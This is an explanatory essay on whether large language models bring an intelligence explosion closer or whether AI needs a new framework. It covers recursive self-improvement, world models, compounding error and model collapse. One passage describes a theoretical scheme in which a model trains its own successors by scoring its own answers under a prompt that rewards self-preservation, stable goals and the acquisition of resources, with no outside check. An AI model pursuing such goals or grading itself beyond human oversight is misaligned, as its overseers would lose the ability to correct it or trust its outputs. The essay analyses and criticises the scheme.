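# Do large language models bring an intelligence explosion closer, or does AI still need a new basic framework?

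## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would a new framework for AI be?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps accelerating because machines become good enough at AI research to build better machines, which are then even better at the research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it had little to do with any existing machine.

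Large language models changed that. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. These models write software, including software for training AI, so they may be a first step in the loop of AI improving AI. Researchers disagree about whether they can take it further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people directed and checked, distinguishes "scaling maximalists" from "paradigm shift advocates". Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of present systems, with AI helping the research, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its demanding sense means a system that matches people across essentially all cognitive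 work. Paradigm shift advocates think present methods will fall short however much computing power companies add. The more radical among them expect that AGI will require a sharp departure from those methods, in which case an intelligence explosion would still depend on a theoretical breakthrough.

People often confuse two questions in this dispute. The first is whether language models can themselves become generally intelligent, and the second is whether they bring an intelligence explosion closer even if they can't. Someone can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

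### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century.

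The wrong date does not refute the inference, but the inference has a gap. The definition compares the machine with any one person, whereas today's AI systems come from laboratories with large staffs and enormous stocks of chips. A machine could outthink each staff member and still speed up AI development only a little, if progress is limited by chips rather than by thinking.

Both sides of this debate can cite Good. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and today's sceptics could agree. Yet the machine he guessed at is rather like those that now exist. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement. Its designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning beforehand, because the network might pick up meaning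 much as a child does. He expected them to find the right settings, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation.

### Helping with research, doing it alone, and accelerating

People confuse three things when they talk about self-improving AI. The first is AI that helps with research, for example by writing the code for an experiment. The second is AI that does the research alone, choosing the question, running the experiment and judging the result. The third is progress that keeps accelerating, with each round of improvement making the next one come faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration when AI systems are enough to keep it going without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. The paper argues against treating full automation of research as enough to produce it, as some writers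 do.

Automating AI research would not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. If AI replaced every researcher tomorrow and worked ten times as fast, progress might run up to ten times faster and then stay at that pace. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement helped with the next by more than the problems grew harder. Good's argument therefore depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point, so there would be no explosion even if every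 generation did its research without people.

Feedback is also possible without full automation, and it is common. Computers, for example, have long helped to design computers. More automation does not guarantee faster results, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field may need it just to maintain its current pace. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the stage that AI had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, which quotes him, adds that people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress.

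Some authors reserve "explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A weaker definition is enough for the dispute over language models, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

### How developers make a current model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather a very large amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned the actual next token the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections, often many billions of them) to lower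 the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network picks up grammar, geography and the syntax of programming languages because they help lower the error, without anyone programming them in.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good responses. This tuning usually also includes comparisons. People or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely.

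The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Developers use a verifier, a source of correctness signals outside the model, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. The model makes many attempts at a problem, typically writing out a chain of thought (intermediate text that it reads back while working toward an answer). The verifier marks each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable. No one has to supply a worked solution, so training can reward solutions that no person wrote down. The method does need a verifier, though, and while a test suite can easily check a program in seconds, there is no similarly easy way to check whether a research direction will produce useful results in three years.

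After developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed until they train it again. The model can still use the text it is given, so a user can teach it the rules of an invented game and play it. Products can also save notes and feed them back in later as more text, but none of this changes the weights.

These stages, applied to deep neural networks that are mostly transformers, make up the current framework. (The transformer is a network design from 2017 that lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it, near or far.)

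### What would count as a new framework

Sceptics sometimes say that "the framework has not been broken". They mean that the field is still stuck in its current framework, and that nobody has yet broken through to a better theory of how machines could learn and think. The phrase can be misread as praise for a theory that has survived every attack.

Changes that might count as a new framework for AI vary in size. The smallest add components that the model can consult, such as a search engine, a calculator, or a store of notes, without changing how the network learns. A new training method is a larger change. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was one, and it left both pretraining and the transformer in place. A new architecture is a larger change still, as when the transformer displaced networks that processed text one token after another. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture,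 proposed by the Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun, would change both the architecture and the training goal. The network would learn abstract representations of the world from observation and would not generate tokens, but it would still be a deep neural network. The largest change would be to replace deep learning itself with a method that does not learn by adjusting the weights of a many-layered network.

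A sensible definition of a "new framework" is a change in how AI systems learn or represent the world that is as large as deep learning or the transformer was. Adding a component to an existing system would not qualify. A new training method usually wouldn't either, though one that let a model retain what it learns from its own experience might. The definition needs to be fixed in advance because otherwise both sides could claim any advance as support, one by calling it the missing breakthrough and the other by calling it a refinement.

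Members of the paradigm shift camp disagree about how large a change is needed. According to Sarma and colleagues, some expect targeted improvements, such as better architectures or closer integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, to bring AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others expect to need a more radical departure and put AGI in the 2050s or later. Only the second view clearly requires a new framework.

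### The sceptical argument in premises

Written out, the case against language models as a road to an explosion runs like this:

1. An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research unaided.
2. Doing AI research unaided needs some capacity X.
3. The current framework cannot supply X.
4. No replacement for the current framework exists.
5. So language models do not bring an intelligence explosion nearer.

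Critics give different accounts of what X is (a model of the world and causal reasoning are popular choices), and the strength of the argument depends on which they choose. Premise 3 makes the strong claim that no model built like today's could ever have X. A test could show that today's models lack X, but a list of their failures isn't enough to show that future models of the same kind must lack it too, so the premise needs a further reason. Premise 4 is the least controversial. Alternatives have been proposed, including LeCun's, but none has displaced language models at the frontier.

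Even premise 1 is open to challenge. Chalmers observes that the recursive path can start without human-level intelligence if a system has some capacity whose growth brings at least a proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that capacity. He offers programming ability as a candidate. If programming ability works that way, and abilities that people care about rise with it, an explosion could begin in a system that is far from general. But he cautions that humans are still the clearest example of a system able to start the process, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent could.

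If premises 1 to 4 are all true, no explosion can start today, and none will start from the current framework alone. But the conclusion in line 5 is about how close an explosion is, and it also requires the premise that language models do not help people find a replacement for that framework. A model that writes and debugs code for a team testing a rival to the transformer may help the team develop that rival sooner, whatever the model itself lacks.

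One version of the sceptical case seems to close only part of this gap. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would, because the invention takes conceptual leaps that present systems cannot reliably make. People would then have to make the leaps, but they do so partly by trying things out, and a tool that speeds up those trials helps even if every idea is human. To reach line 5, a sceptic must also hold that the leaps alone determine how soon a new architecture arrives, or that language models do some harm that cancels their help.

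### Chalmers's condition, and an attempt to apply it

Chalmers describes three steps to an intelligence explosion: people build AI of at least human level, that AI leads to AI more intelligent than any human, and that in turn leads to AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. A language model that became general would not necessarily lead to the second step, which depends on how the first AI was made. The method must be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning was likely to be extendible, because researchers could improve the learning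 algorithm and run it for longer.

Language models have been very extendible so far, but the condition is met only if they can be extended past the human level. Their improvement below that level is encouraging but doesn't prove that they can.

Chalmers argues that if people reach AI by a method that is not extendible, that AI will probably be a great help in finding a method that is, which bears directly on the sceptic's missing premise. His example is brain emulation, where emulated people running on fast hardware or in large clusters could do the research. But this example assumes workers who already match humans, and sceptics think language models do not. The argument makes it plausible that AI built by a non-extendible method could help find an extendible one, but how much a less than general system helps has to be measured.

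Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Large Language Models*, tried to turn the extendibility condition into a test that a language model could pass or fail. The two researchers, at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, imagine a model that trains its own successors. It writes tasks for itself, answers them, and scores its own answers. Training then lowers the quantity

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) ),

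where *x* is the task, *y*₁ the better answer, *y*₂ the worse one, *r* the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The wider the gap between the two scores, the lower the quantity. In ordinary preference training the judgement of which answer is better comes from outside. In this scheme the score *r* comes from the model itself, following a prompt that rewards self-preservation, stable goals, greater intelligence and the acquisition of resources.

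Each round of training produces a new model. Let *c*(*t*) be the complexity of the programs that the model from round *t* can write, and let γ be the complexity of the code for the whole training process. Ishizaki and Sugiyama suppose that *c*(*t*) rises from round to round until it reaches a maximum, *c*max, which depends on the model's weights, the self-improvement prompt and the data at the start. Their condition is *c*max > γ. In their poster *Will Modern AI Reach Singularity?*, they say that a model that exceeds the complexity of "fully self-coding" becomes an extendible method.

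Ishizaki and Sugiyama's idea is attractive because it puts the ceiling in one symbol that the two camps could argue about, but it is of limited use as a test. Their work is theoretical. They ran no experiment, citing cost and danger, and they give no way of measuring either side of the inequality. A model that can write out its own training code has shown only that it can produce another model like itself, while extendibility requires it to produce a better one. And because the model grades its own work, no outside check would catch it if it overrated its answers and trained the next model to do the same.

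Complexity may be the wrong thing to measure. A working transformer takes only a few hundred lines of code, which many programmers could have written in 2010 if someone had told them what to write. The hard part was knowing which lines were worth writing. If a new framework is equally short, a model could easily meet Ishizaki and Sugiyama's threshold and still be no closer to discovering the framework.

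### What language models might do to the date

Language models may themselves become the general system. If they do, Premise 3 is false, and what follows depends on whether the method extends further and whether the proportionality thesis holds.

Another is that they do not become general themselves but help people find their successor. Good thought that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" partnership. He gave the example of a chess player using a computer, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the human supplying imagination. He expected this division to change, because a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine. If research is like chess in this respect, the human share of the work could shrink considerably before any machine was general.

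Language models could instead delay the explosion by diverting effort from the successor. Money, chips and talented people go to the approach that already sells. Sarma and colleagues put the largest technology firms' annual investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion, based on plans for 2025. They note that a firm may spend this much because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if it is not convinced that the approach will reach AGI. A researcher with a different idea has to compete with these firms for staff and computing time. The diversion need not be total, since a rival approach that also ran on neural networks could use much of the same hardware. Language models can also help research on the successor while drawing effort away from it, so a finding that they make individual researchers faster would not by itself show that the successor arrives sooner.

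## What do critics say current systems lack?

Critics disagree about what language models lack. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were not intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input, were poor at operating a computer, and could not retain what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade.

At least one item on the list, computer use, was already improving quickly under the current framework. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, had risen from about 15 per cent to 65–70 per cent in a year and a quarter (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

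Current systems may also lack several things rather than one. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others. If so, neither scaling nor one new architecture would be enough. But an intelligence explosion may not require meeting every constraint. For example, Bakshi objects that a system whose symbols have no connection to the world could not be a witness or a party to a contract, but an AI would not need to be either to design better AI.

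### World models

Yann LeCun thinks that intelligent planning depends on a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, especially the results of a given action. He thinks that training on text does not produce a good one. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his view that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence.

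LeCun often compares the data that children and language models learn from. His slides from September 2025 put a four-year-old's visual input at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes and a language model's training text at 0.9 × 10¹⁴, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. These totals prove little, because they differ by only about a fifth and visual input is far more repetitive than text. His better point is about the kind of data, since children learn a great deal about balance, friction and breakage that nobody writes down.

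Training a network to predict video pixel by pixel has its own problem. When a glass falls off a table, anyone can predict that it will break, but nobody can predict the shape of every shard, and a network that has to draw the next frame spends much of its effort on the shards. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids drawing the frame. An encoder *f* turns the present observation *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), and does the same to a later observation *y*. A predictor *g* then tries to get from the first list to the second, given the action *a* taken in between. In a simple version, training lowers

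‖ *g*( *f*(*x*), *a* ) − *f*(*y*) ‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. The encoder can leave out the shards, because nothing in this quantity requires it to reconstruct them.

The encoder could also turn every observation into the same list, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, describes the usual remedy, an extra training term that keeps information in the representation. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) explains that one such term pushes the lists toward a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which spreads them out.

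To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal. This is much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot version from Meta, takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. LeCun also wants a hierarchy of predictors. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, a high level chooses the transport and the route, while a low level deals with obstacles on the way.

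The AI publication Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that a robot running V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before, but that planning by simulation is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a newer design in which a single network learns both to predict states and to propose actions.

The main reply to LeCun is that language models may already have world models of a kind. In *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, the computer scientist Guojie Li (2025) suggests that large models have become more than parrots and have formed world models with some predictive power. He still thinks the basic theory of AI has had no fundamental breakthrough, and he compares its present state to physics in Galileo's time.

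Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that observation alone cannot in general reveal what an intervention would do. The argument rests on a standard result. If two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. This limit applies to passive video as much as to text, and training on actions, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, is one way to address it. Language models can also partly get around it, because people write down the results of experiments, and a model that can run code can change one line and see what happens.

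The predictions that matter for an intelligence explosion are the ones an AI researcher needs to make. A household robot must predict how cups and doors behave, whereas an AI researcher must mostly predict how a change in code or data will affect a training run, and the records of those runs are text and numbers. LeCun acknowledged to Wired that language models are "becoming really good at generating code", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He denies that this leads to human-level intelligence, but that is a claim about generality and leaves open how much good code speeds up research.

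JEPA would be a new framework if it replaced token prediction, but a component if it served as a module that a language model consults about physical scenes. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* reports that LeCun's company now presents world models as a complementary path. If so, the company has moved toward the milder position that JEPA is a component.

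### Compounding error

LeCun's other well-known objection is about how language models write. They produce one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever undoes one. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

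P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1 per cent per token, the chance that a 500-token answer, roughly a page, is correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Reducing the error rate only delays the decline, because at 5,000 tokens the better model's chance also falls to about 0.7 per cent. LeCun concluded in his slides that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

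The algebra is correct, so any mistake must lie in the assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out. The assumption that no error is ever undone does even more of the work. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a process that can move off track and back again. If an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and one that is off track recovers with probability *r*, the chance of being on track after *n* steps is

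*r*/(*r* + *e*) + [*e*/(*r* + *e*)] (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

When *r* = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the chance at 500 tokens is about 91 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent, and it stays there however long the answer gets. This value of *r* is only an illustration. Miranda proposes to measure whether real systems with a verifier follow the recoverable pattern, but reports no results yet.

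In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern observed that a model reasoning in text can produce a wrong answer, revise it, and finish with the right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk of error. They cite measurements in which only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. A page of 500 tokens would contain about 45 of these key tokens. If each fails 1 per cent of the time and the rest almost never fail, the page has about a 64 per cent chance (0.99⁴⁵) of containing no errors. But if key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text as it grows, that chance still declines exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues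 avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and they acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data.

A model may not recover from an error, and an error left in the text can make later steps worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model in which the failure rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the rate when nothing has yet gone wrong and *c* measures how much earlier errors contaminate later steps. With *q* at 0.1 per cent and *c* at 0.01, the failure rate at the 500th step would be about 14 per cent. Nobody has fitted those numbers to data either. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal account of decay, based on a measure in which later tokens never undo an earlier error. That measure suits an email the model has already sent better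 than a draft proof it can still rewrite.

Developers can raise the recovery rate within the current framework. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates and corrects its work segment by segment. A proof checker or test suite can also reject a bad step. Compounding error therefore calls for components and training methods rather than a new framework. It remains a serious problem where no easy check exists, as in the choice of a research direction, because neither formula gives reason to expect the model to catch its own mistakes there.

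### Symbols and composition

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that apply to any input. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, the network tends to copy every digit except the last, which it writes as 0. A one-line program that sets the output equal to the input would not make this mistake, because it contains a variable that can stand for any number.

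Marcus concluded that AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols alongside neural networks, a combination known as a hybrid or neurosymbolic system. He and Ernest Davis expressed the same concern when they argued, in Bakshi's summary, that statistical pattern recognition is not enough to combine knowledge as robustly as people do.

Today's language models can copy strings they have never seen, so the example from 2001 no longer shows a limit of the leading systems. Another reply is that those systems are already partly hybrid. A model asked to multiply two thirty-digit numbers can write a line of Python and run it, and the Python interpreter is the kind of symbolic machine Marcus wanted. Arbuzov and colleagues describe a mathematics system that runs Python where the model is most uncertain. They also cite a 2023 experiment on the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24.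 GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of the puzzles on its own and 74 per cent when a search program explored several branches of its reasoning, with no change to the model's weights.

Marcus can cite this result as evidence that developers adopted hybrids after all. His opponents can cite it as support for the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who holds that general methods that use more computation beat knowledge built in by hand. They can point out that nobody gave GPT-4 a theory of arithmetic puzzles, and that the Python interpreter has no built-in theory of the problems that models use it to solve.

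Marcus still has a point about the division of labour. The interpreter applies rules without error, but the neural network decides which rule to apply, and if it misreads the problem, the program will correctly solve the wrong one. Translating problems into programs more accurately would reduce such failures, and developers can train models to do this wherever the results can be checked. On this evidence, filling the gap requires a component, the interpreter, that coding systems already have. Interpreters suit AI research unusually well because so much of the work ends up as code.

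### Continual learning

Employees learn from their mistakes and can become far better at a job within months. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns one day has to be given back to it as text the next. Patel considers this the main thing that stops him from handing real jobs to models. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. A model picking clips from a transcript might do "a seven-out-of-ten job", he told Amodei, but he had no continuing way to help it improve as he could with a person.

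Amodei replied that models may not need to learn on the job. He argued that they start with far broader knowledge than any new employee, and that they also learn from their context, the text they can use at one time. He compared this to a weaker, shorter-lived form of human on-the-job learning, and said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He cited programming as evidence. The model could read the whole codebase, so engineers rarely complained that it had not spent a year at the company.

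Patel objected that few other jobs have a written memory like a codebase. He also doubted that contexts would keep growing, since they had stayed at roughly the same length for about two years and users reported that quality fell when contexts were very full. Amodei called longer context an engineering problem. Developers have to train on long texts and then find enough chip memory to hold a record of every token. If a job produced 30,000 tokens a day worth remembering, it would fill a million-token context in 33 days, and six months of work would need more than five million tokens.

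The obvious way to extend a model's context is to give it notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent whose weights stayed fixed but which stored the outcomes of its attempts, and corrections to them, in an external memory. It reported that Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often with this memory as with a fixed reference library, that Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, and that the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. So notes can carry more than facts. But *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) calls carried-over summaries "a workaround, not learning", because they compete for space and degrade each time the system compresses them again. It explores a cycle modelled on sleep, in which the model first collects new material in context and training then moves it into the weights.

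Some reasons for keeping weights fixed have little to do with what networks can learn. A released model's benchmark results, safety reviews and customer tests apply only to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of this certification, more than the expense of computing, as the main drawback of learning after release. New training can also overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid both problems by periodically training and testing a new model. That can add lessons many users share, but it is slow and does little to teach a model one editor's taste. However, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* asks what a model's learning on the fly would be worth if a replacement arrived every two months.

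Thomas argues that progress toward AGI is limited by theory, not by data or scale, and might not be satisfied even by a model that updated its weights in use. Training can only produce models that the architecture allows. Going beyond those requires someone to change the architecture or add something like an external memory, which Thomas classes as outside engineering rather than a product of the system's own knowledge. This account fits a single model well but is less accurate for a laboratory where language models write some of the code for the next architecture, because the models then do part of the outside engineering.

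Notes and longer contexts add components to the existing framework. Lasting learning in the weights, without loss of earlier skills, might be a large enough change to count as a new one, though Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, was more reserved in May 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports him saying that he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years earlier, but that they still cannot learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Research teams write down much of their experience in code, logs and papers. If the skill of choosing good experiments can also be written down, fixed weights will hinder AI research less than they hinder video editing.

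### Goals and experience

Sutton's objection is more fundamental than a lack of memory. He argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, and learns from what happens. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so the agent has nothing to learn from. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a favourite of people who want to scale language models, but Li reports that Sutton doesn't think these models will lead to AGI.

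In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, propose an alternative. They want agents whose experience comes in long, continuous streams instead of short conversations. The agents would act on their environment and observe it directly. Their rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as a heart rate or an exam result, instead of from a person judging in advance whether an action looks good. They would plan in whatever terms work, not only in human language.

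Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Sutton developed with Andrew Barto, shows how learning can run alongside acting. Let *V*(*s*) be the reward that the agent expects to collect from situation *s* onward. After one step it has received a reward *R* and reached a new situation *s*′, and it adjusts the estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [ *R* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) ].

The bracket measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected. The number γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The agent needs no human examples and doesn't have to wait for the task to end, so it can keep learning for as long as it acts.

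Developers have adopted part of this programme. They use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which gives a language model a goal and rewards it for results. Amodei told Patel that gains from this training were scaling across a wide variety of tasks, as gains from pretraining had. Patel raised the objection, in Sutton's spirit, that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built practice environments to learn Excel. Amodei answered that the purpose is to build general ability, not to teach every skill. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and general ability came when developers trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects a broad range of practice tasks to have the same effect.

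This reply addresses the complaint about goals better than the complaint about experience. People still choose the tasks and the tests, and the learning stops when developers release the model. Agents that set their own subgoals and never stopped learning would count as a new framework, even if they were still built around a transformer.

However, an agent with the goals and the stream of experience that Sutton asks for can still learn far more slowly than a person. LeCun complained in his slides that reinforcement learning requires "insane amounts of trials." Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer, and still makes odd mistakes.

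### Data efficiency

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, regards this slowness as the fundamental problem. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every trick, and another who practises for 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to the better career. Sutskever thinks present models resemble the first student. He still sees a role for computing power, and Transformer quotes him as saying that the field has returned to an "age of research", "just with big computers".

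Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, while no person hears or reads anything close to a trillion words. But LeCun estimates that a young child takes in more bytes of data than a language model does. Both comparisons can be true because they count different things. It is hard to use both against language models at once, though, since children are not learning from very little data if sight counts as training data.

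Amodei conceded to Patel that this is a real puzzle, but guessed that it does not matter. A model starts from random weights, while a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. So he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and learning in context somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a child should be compared with a model that has finished training, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples. Patel asked why, in that case, companies still pay for so many practice environments. Amodei answered that breadth produces generalisation. That explains the spending, but it also confirms that learning in context is not yet enough by itself.

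When data is plentiful, scale can hide how inefficiently a model learns. A company pays to train a model once and can then run many copies, so a model that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person may still cost less to use. But if something has happened only four times, the company can't buy a thousand examples of it. The newest AI research often has similarly few examples to learn from, because each large training run is expensive and yields one result. A researcher, human or machine, has to decide what to try next from a handful of results.

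None of the components that help with the other gaps clearly closes this one. Search and code can extract more from a given set of results, and small experiments can replace large ones when their findings hold at larger scales. If models need to generalise from as few cases as a good scientist does, the ability Sutskever says they lack is the best candidate for the missing capacity X, and they may need a new way of learning to acquire it. Whether the current framework can eventually provide it depends on whether generalisation keeps improving as models and their training grow.

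## Do mathematical results rule out general or self-improving language models?

A proof that the current framework cannot supply some capacity would settle the question before anyone built a larger model. Two mathematical results may seem to provide such a proof, one about models that learn from their own output and the other about learning human behaviour from examples. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) also argues that neural networks cannot reach AGI at any scale, but on conceptual grounds, without a theorem.

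### Models that learn only from themselves

In one picture of recursive self-improvement, a model writes the training data for its successor, which then writes the data for the next model. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, analyses this loop when nothing enters it from outside. Let *Q*ₜ be the probabilities that model *t* gives to every possible text. The successor, *Q*, trains on samples from *Q*ₜ in the ordinary way, by lowering its prediction error, which on average is

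*H*(*Q*ₜ) + *D*(*Q*ₜ ‖ *Q*).

The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which does not depend on the successor. The second measures how far the successor's probabilities are from its parent's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So with unlimited samples and a network that can represent any distribution, the best possible successor is an exact copy of its parent.

The copies get worse when samples are limited. Suppose the model is a bell curve, and each generation draws *n* numbers from the curve and fits a new curve to them. A sample clusters more tightly around its own mean than around the true one, so the expected variance shrinks by the factor (*n* − 1)/*n* each time. At *n* = 100, about 13 per cent of the variance remains after 200 generations (0.99²⁰⁰). The centre also drifts over those generations, typically by about nine-tenths of the original standard deviation.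 Correcting the formula could keep the variance constant on average over many runs, but the curve would still narrow in most individual runs.

Zenil proves a similar result for any finite list of items. If diversity is the probability that two random draws differ, it is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* each generation, where *N* is the number of samples. The loss is slow when *N* is large. With a million samples, 200 generations would remove only 0.02 per cent of the diversity. Rare items are lost more easily. An item expected to appear once among the *N* samples has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing, and in a closed loop it can then never return.

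### Model collapse and the reply to it

Researchers call this degeneration model collapse. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. By Zenil's account, they showed the effect in both mixtures of bell curves and language models. Diversity fell quickly, and the rarest cases in the original distribution disappeared first.

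Earlier studies of model collapse had largely assumed that each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers add new data to the old instead. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to the old ones. Performance also declined, though more slowly, when they trained on an equally large collection that was wholly synthetic, so the extra quantity of data alone did not explain the difference.

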